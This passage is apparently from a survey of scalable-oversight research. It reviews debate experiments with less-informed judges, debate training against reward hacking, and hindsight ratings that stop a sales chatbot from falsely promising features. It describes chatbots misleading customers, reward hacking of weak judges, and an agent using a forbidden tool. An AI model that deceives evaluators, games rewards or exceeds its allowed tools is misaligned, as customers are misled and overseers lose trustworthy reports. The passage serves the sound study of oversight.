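Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested this with judges who could not see the evidence (*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, 2024). The questions were about science-fiction stories with a median length of about 7,000 tokens. The debaters could read the story, while the judge saw only the question, two possible answers and a debate of up to 900 words. A program marked each quotation that matched the story, so the judge knew which quotations to trust. For comparison, judges questioned a single consultant, who argued for the wrong answer half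 the time.

| What the judge had | Accuracy of model judges | Accuracy of human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 48% | 60% |
| One consultant | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| The whole story | 92.5% | at least 89%, from earlier work |

Debate closed a little over 60% of the accuracy gap between model judges who knew nothing about the story and those who could read it. Khan and colleagues then made the speakers more persuasive by generating several versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model found most convincing. This made the model judges more accurate in debates but less accurate with a single consultant. It also helped debaters more when they argued for the correct answer than for the wrong one.

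This result should be read with the checked quotations in mind, because they gave the judge part of the hidden text and so more to go on than the debaters' word. A seller can keep unfavourable evidence to himself, but a debater's opponent has the same evidence and gains by showing it. If neither side could prove what the story said, the judge might face two equally plausible accounts.

These experiments used models from 2023, and most later tests have studied judges that are less capable than the debaters rather than less informed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the earlier work and reports that debate has helped most consistently when the judge can't see the source text. When the debaters have no extra information, debate doesn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

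In their own experiments, Carro and colleagues had debaters based on Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. The judges lacked expertise, but no text was hidden from them. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken view of the topic. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, still only slightly better than a coin toss, while a single consultant made no reliable difference. When the human judges answered a related question after a debate, their accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but this rise could easily be due to chance. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this fall could also be due to chance.

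Debate can also be used for training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve math problems with rewards from a weaker model. When the judge saw only the solution, its ratings kept rising even after accuracy began to fall. When a critic also argued against each solution, accuracy peaked slightly higher, at 74.7% instead of 72.6%, and stayed near its peak. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%. The critic had to be limited to 150 words or fewer, because without a limit it soon won almost every debate. The question contained everything needed to check an answer, so this experiment also concerns the judge's skill.

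A stronger judge benefits less from debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that debate's advantage over a single consultant shrank when the judge was a larger model, because the larger model handled the consultant better. People may not do as well. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) finds that in conversations with one AI model, people who were unsure of the answer found true and false claims equally persuasive, though false claims were less persuasive to people who were already confident of the truth.

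Debate can bring out facts that both agents know and at least one can prove. It is less useful for facts that neither agent noticed, a particular risk when both are copies of the same model. It also can't settle what happened in a room without a camera if only one agent was there.

### Waiting for the consequences

When an evaluator has to predict the consequences of an agent's work, the agent can influence that prediction. Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three available has it. A sales chatbot that can see the specifications may tell her this or falsely claim that one of them does. She would be pleased with the false claim until the television arrived and she discovered that it wasn't 8K.

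Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose to collect her rating after she has seen the consequences. Let $U(s)$ be the value to her of what she goes on to do if the true state is $s$. At the end of the conversation, she expects

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \sum_s b(s)\,U(s)$$

where $b$ is the belief that the conversation has given her. Liang and colleagues replace her belief with a prediction $P_W$ from a model of the world that has not seen the conversation:

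$$V_{\text{hindsight}} = \sum_s P_W(s)\,U(s)$$

The chatbot can still affect what she buys, but it can no longer earn a better rating by making her expect too much. Waiting for real consequences would be slow and might harm people, so a language model simulates the consequences. The simulated customer decides what to buy, learns how the purchase turned out and only then gives her rating.

In the main experiment, a customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one whose purchase lacked the required feature scored −1. Otherwise, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid. When Liang and colleagues trained a chatbot on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while the true score fell below zero. Training on ratings given with simulated hindsight raised both. A language model played the customer during training, and 200 people later tried the finished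 chatbots in an online study.

| Average result with human customers | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Someone who looked only at the immediate ratings would have found the two chatbots about equally good.

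Liang and colleagues correctly argue that errors in the world model give the chatbot no reason to mislead, because nothing it says can affect them. However, these errors can also remove its reason to inform. Suppose the world model lacks data on which televisions have 8K resolution and assigns each a 30% chance of having it. Buying the cheapest one then has an average score of $0.3 - 0.7 = -0.4$, whether or not it has the feature. Training would teach the chatbot to discourage every purchase, including the good ones. Giving the world model the specifications that the chatbot has would avoid this problem.

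Hindsight also shows only the consequences of the choice the customer made. In the human study, people who bought nothing received no further information before their second rating, so a customer whom the chatbot had talked out of buying a suitable television would never learn that it would have suited her. Liang and colleagues add that a simple simulation may not be enough for long processes with many stages.

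Waiting works for hidden states, such as a missing feature or a fault in a program, that eventually affect something the evaluator notices. It tells her less about how the agent got its result. If an agent has taken a correct answer from a forbidden tool, the answer will still be correct a year later, so she needs a record of the agent's actions to find out where it came from.
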